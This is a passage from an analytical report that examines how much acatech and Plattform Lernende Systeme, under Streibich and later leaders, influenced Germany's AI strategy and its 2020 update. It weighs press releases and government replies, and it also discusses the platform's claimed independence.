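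Streibich's long-term answer was a large home market, which he lamented that Europe lacked in the bdvb aktuell interview. He was willing to see Germany pay an extra hundred billion euros a year for it, more than half of the EU's annual budget at the time, but he argued that Germany would benefit most. The 2021 paper supports his diagnosis but not the sum. According to the paper, Europe's leading providers of business platforms are worth only about a tenth as much as their American counterparts, partly because the European market is so fragmented.

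In the same issue of the magazine, the economist Paul Welfens objected to large EU transfers because, he argued, experience showed that spending from the structural funds, the EU's main aid for poorer regions, was inefficient. The objection only partly applies to Streibich, who was thinking of a common economic area, not regional aid. But differences in national law, such as those behind the many payroll systems Streibich had complained about, do not disappear when a member state pays more. Governments have to agree on common rules, and he did not explain how the money would get them to do so.

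## What role did acatech and the platform claim in advising the government, and does the record support it?

Streibich made most of his arguments in public, through press releases and an interview. Plattform Lernende Systeme claimed a more direct role, saying in 2018 that it had helped to shape the AI strategy. The government confirmed that members of the platform had taken part in its consultation, but did not confirm that their advice had changed anything.

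### The claims of 2018

The cabinet approved the key points of the strategy on 18 July 2018. About a week later, Plattform Lernende Systeme announced in *Platform supports German Federal Government's AI strategy* that it would support the strategy's "further development and implementation". It promised that its roughly 200 experts would contribute recommendations and application scenarios to the public debate, and that members would take part in the ministries' upcoming consultation.

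On 15 November, the day the cabinet adopted the strategy, Plattform Lernende Systeme made a larger claim, saying it had "already made a major contribution" to the strategy's development. Its evidence was that 19 of its members had taken part in the six specialist forums, where about 140 experts in all advised the government.

Nineteen of the 140 experts, about 14 percent, came from the platform, so its people had access to the ministries while the strategy was taking shape. That doesn't establish that they spoke for the platform or that the ministries followed their advice. Some of them would probably have been invited anyway, because a government that invites 140 experts to discuss AI in Germany will draw on much the same companies and institutes as the platform did when it recruited its own 200.

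On 5 November, Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, received the government's answer to its question about what role the platform would play in drafting, implementing and evaluating the strategy (Bundesregierung, 2018). The government replied in one sentence that platform members had joined the online consultation and attended the forums as experts. It did not address the platform's role in implementation or evaluation, although it did say that a labour ministry think tank would study how companies use AI. This reply is somewhat at odds with the platform's promise in July, but the government also said that it was still discussing how to implement the strategy.

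When the government announced the finished strategy on its website de.digital, it said it had taken account of 109 comments from the online consultation and the results of the six forums. It didn't mention the platform.

Good evidence for a "major contribution" would be a proposal that was missing from the July key points, was raised by a platform member in a forum, and then appeared in the November strategy. Possible examples are the minimum numbers the government set for professorships and AI trainers in November. In July it had promised only to fund new AI chairs and suggested that the Mittelstand 4.0 centres could help smaller firms. It is unclear whether experts or officials came up with the numbers.

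### acatech's earlier influence

The evidence of influence is better for acatech, but it concerns work from before Streibich's presidency. In its key points of July 2018, the federal government wrote that it was building on recommendations dated 20 March 2017 from the High-Tech Forum's specialist forum on autonomous systems (Bundesregierung, 2018). According to its annual report for 2018, acatech contributed several studies on AI and autonomous systems to the High-Tech Forum between 2015 and 2017.

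Documents link acatech's studies, through an official advisory body, to the paper from which the ministries developed the strategy. It is harder to say how much the studies influenced the strategy, because the government also listed an expert hearing that Merkel had called on 29 May 2018 and the ministries' own preparatory work, and didn't say which ideas came from which source. Streibich was still running Software AG when the forum made its recommendations, so he can't take credit for them.

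In April 2018, replying to questions from the Greens, the Bundesregierung (2018) announced a "master plan" for AI that would build on both the forum's recommendations and the platform's work. By July the master plan had become the AI strategy, and the government no longer listed the platform's work among the strategy's foundations. The simplest explanation is that the platform had only started work at the beginning of 2018 and had little to offer yet.

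### The research consortium

The governing parties had once planned a larger role for the platform, which was a discussion network. Their coalition agreement called for a national research consortium for AI and machine learning to grow out of it, as the Greens recalled in their questions.

The government kept the idea of a consortium but changed who would form it. In the July key points, it planned to fund more competence centres for machine learning and connect them with existing research institutes to form the consortium. The platform appeared in a different chapter, where its job was to organise dialogue and develop application scenarios. In its own announcement that month, the platform described the consortium in the same way and claimed no part in it.

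In its strategy update, the Bundesregierung (2020) reported that work on the consortium had laid the foundation for an internationally recognised research network. This network appears to be the six competence centres.

The government gave no reason for the change in these documents, but the centres were the more practical choice. They had their own researchers and budgets, whereas the platform's members were volunteers with jobs elsewhere. The research ministry was also already funding such centres through a programme of about 30 million euros that had begun in October 2017. By November 2018 it had approved four centres.

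### What the government used in 2020

The 2020 update is a fairer test of the platform's influence, because by then its working groups had been active for almost three years. The government named the platform twice. It described both the AI map and the working groups' continuing analysis of AI as part of its monitoring of the field, and it planned to work with the platform to prepare examples of successful AI use. It also linked to a study on the platform's website about AI in university teaching.

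The update shows more clearly what the government did with the work of some other bodies.

| Body | How the government used its work, according to the 2020 update |
|---|---|
| Commission on Competition Law 4.0 | Put several of its recommendations into a competition bill |
| DIN and DKE, two standards organisations | Made their roadmap for AI standards the basis of a follow-up programme |
| The Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI | Took up "relevant" ideas from its work in every field of action |
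| Seven specialist forums | Drew on their feedback to set the update's priorities |
| Labour ministry's AI Observatory | Gave it the task of developing indicators to check the strategy's implementation |
| Plattform Lernende Systeme | Cited its analysis and AI map, and planned joint examples of AI use |

Readers can compare the competition commission's recommendations with the bill, whereas the platform's entries describe services that it performed or was going to perform. These entries suggest that the platform at least partly kept its July 2018 promise to help with implementation. They provide little evidence that it shaped policy, although platform members may also have sat in the seven forums.

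One of the steering committee's recommendations resembles part of the 2020 update, but this is poor evidence that the committee persuaded the government, which already held the view. In November 2020 the platform's steering committee proposed that the strictness of AI rules should depend on a system's "criticality". About two weeks later, the government called in its update for a degree of transparency and control suited to the risk. It had already told the Greens in April 2018 that it seemed sensible to vary control according to how strongly a system affects people's participation in society.

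The best argument for the platform's influence is that it may have left no written record. Anja Karliczek co-chaired the steering committee, and her ministry was one of the three responsible for the strategy. She could have heard an idea at a meeting and passed it on to her officials without anyone publishing a recommendation. This is plausible, but it can't be checked from the published documents.

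In her foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2020 progress report, *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten*, Karliczek announced that the government would now update the strategy. She thanked the platform's members for their work and praised the platform for encouraging exchange and illustrating the opportunities and challenges of AI, but she did not credit it with any part of the strategy.

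Streibich's own claim was modest too. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI gestalten* (2020), a press release from the day before the cabinet adopted the update, he promised that the platform would continue to provide "Impulse" (ideas or stimulus) for the public discussion of AI, but he did not mention advising ministers.

### Independent of whom?

In the progress report, the platform described itself as an "unabhängiger Makler", an independent broker that brings different perspectives together. It also said there that the research ministry had founded it and that Karliczek and Streibich chaired its steering committee. The ministry also appoints the committee's members. In its April 2018 reply to the Greens, the government counted the platform among its own advisory bodies, whose recommendations it used when deciding what AI research to fund.

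"Independent" makes more sense if the platform meant that it favoured no single company or interest group. That is a reasonable description of its working groups, where trade unionists and people from NGOs sit alongside scientists and managers. The steering committee under Streibich was narrower, with mostly company representatives and no one from a trade union or NGO. The platform also wasn't neutral about AI policy, since one of its stated aims was to make Germany a leading supplier of the technology.

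Independence from the government is harder to defend. Some committee members belonged to organisations that received money from the ministry. DFKI, the AI research centre of committee member Wolfgang Wahlster, had a framework contract with the ministry worth about 30 million euros for 2018 to 2022. Such funding gives people a reason not to attack the ministry's plans, especially in a committee that the minister chairs, though it is normal in a field where the state funds much of the research and doesn't mean that anyone gave bad advice. The platform's two press releases on the strategy in 2018 contained no criticism of it. Bitkom, which had no such tie to the ministry through its leadership, publicly criticised the strategy's funding.

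acatech had more distance from any one ministry. It elects its own presidents, and its money comes from both the federal government and the Länder. In 2018 they raised its yearly funding from 2.5 million to 3.75 million euros, with the whole increase coming from Bavaria. In its annual report, acatech called its advice independent, based on science and directed at the common good. It stressed that its scientific members work unpaid and that its senate includes people from trade unions and NGOs as well as companies and research organisations.

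These arrangements make it difficult for a minister to dictate what acatech recommends, but they do less to keep its advice critical when it shares the government's enthusiasm. In the preface to the same report, Streibich and Spath promised to do all they could to help make Germany and Europe leading locations for AI, which was also the government's goal. Advisers who share a government's goal can still criticise its methods, but they are less likely to ask whether the goal is realistic.

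When opposition parties asked about the platform in 2018, they mainly wanted to know what it would do. The Greens complained that the coalition's plans for AI were vague. Die Linke also asked about the consultancy Roland Berger, the only private contractor involved in drafting the strategy. Neither party used these questions to challenge the platform's independence.

### The platform under the High-Tech Agenda

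The arrangement continued after Streibich. The ministry, now responsible for research, technology and space, still appoints the steering committee, and an acatech president still chairs its meetings. Claudia Eckert chaired the two most recent meetings on which the platform has published reports, both with the research minister, Dorothee Bär.

The 16th meeting dealt with the High-Tech Agenda, the government's technology programme, under which AI is to generate at least ten percent of German economic output by 2030. Plattform Lernende Systeme reported that committee members asked for clear, measurable targets and coordination across ministries. The platform, by then about eight years old, also offered itself as a mediator because it combines technical knowledge of AI with ethical, social and legal perspectives. It wanted the agenda to make more use of this approach on questions such as liability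 and public acceptance.

At its 17th meeting, on 22 June 2026, the committee discussed the agenda's AI roadmap, which contains 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). The committee had asked for measurable targets, but it was at most one of several influences on the roadmap. Bitkom had made the same demand in 2020, and the government was already planning a roadmap at the time of the 16th meeting.

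Its comments in June were mostly about carrying out the plan. Eckert said the government should consider early on how the measures depend on one another. Others raised the effects on work and sustainability, and asked for funding that can keep pace with AI. In November, a government task force presented an AI roadmap, apparently the same one, at the Digital Summit. Comparing the June and November versions would be a simple way to check whether any of these comments changed it.

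The committee's view of AI risk seems to have become more concrete between the two meetings. At the 16th, members agreed that speculation about superintelligence should not distract from real technical developments. In June 2026 they heard Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of TU Darmstadt warn that AI agents could automate cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and they discussed the need to address such risks more clearly.

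At the June meeting, Susanne Boll, who heads the platform's working group on business models, reported that small and medium-sized companies account for almost half of Germany's economic output, but relatively few of them use AI on a large scale. Following the meeting, the platform will analyse what makes AI succeed in key industries. This is close to the joint examples that the government wanted from it in 2020.
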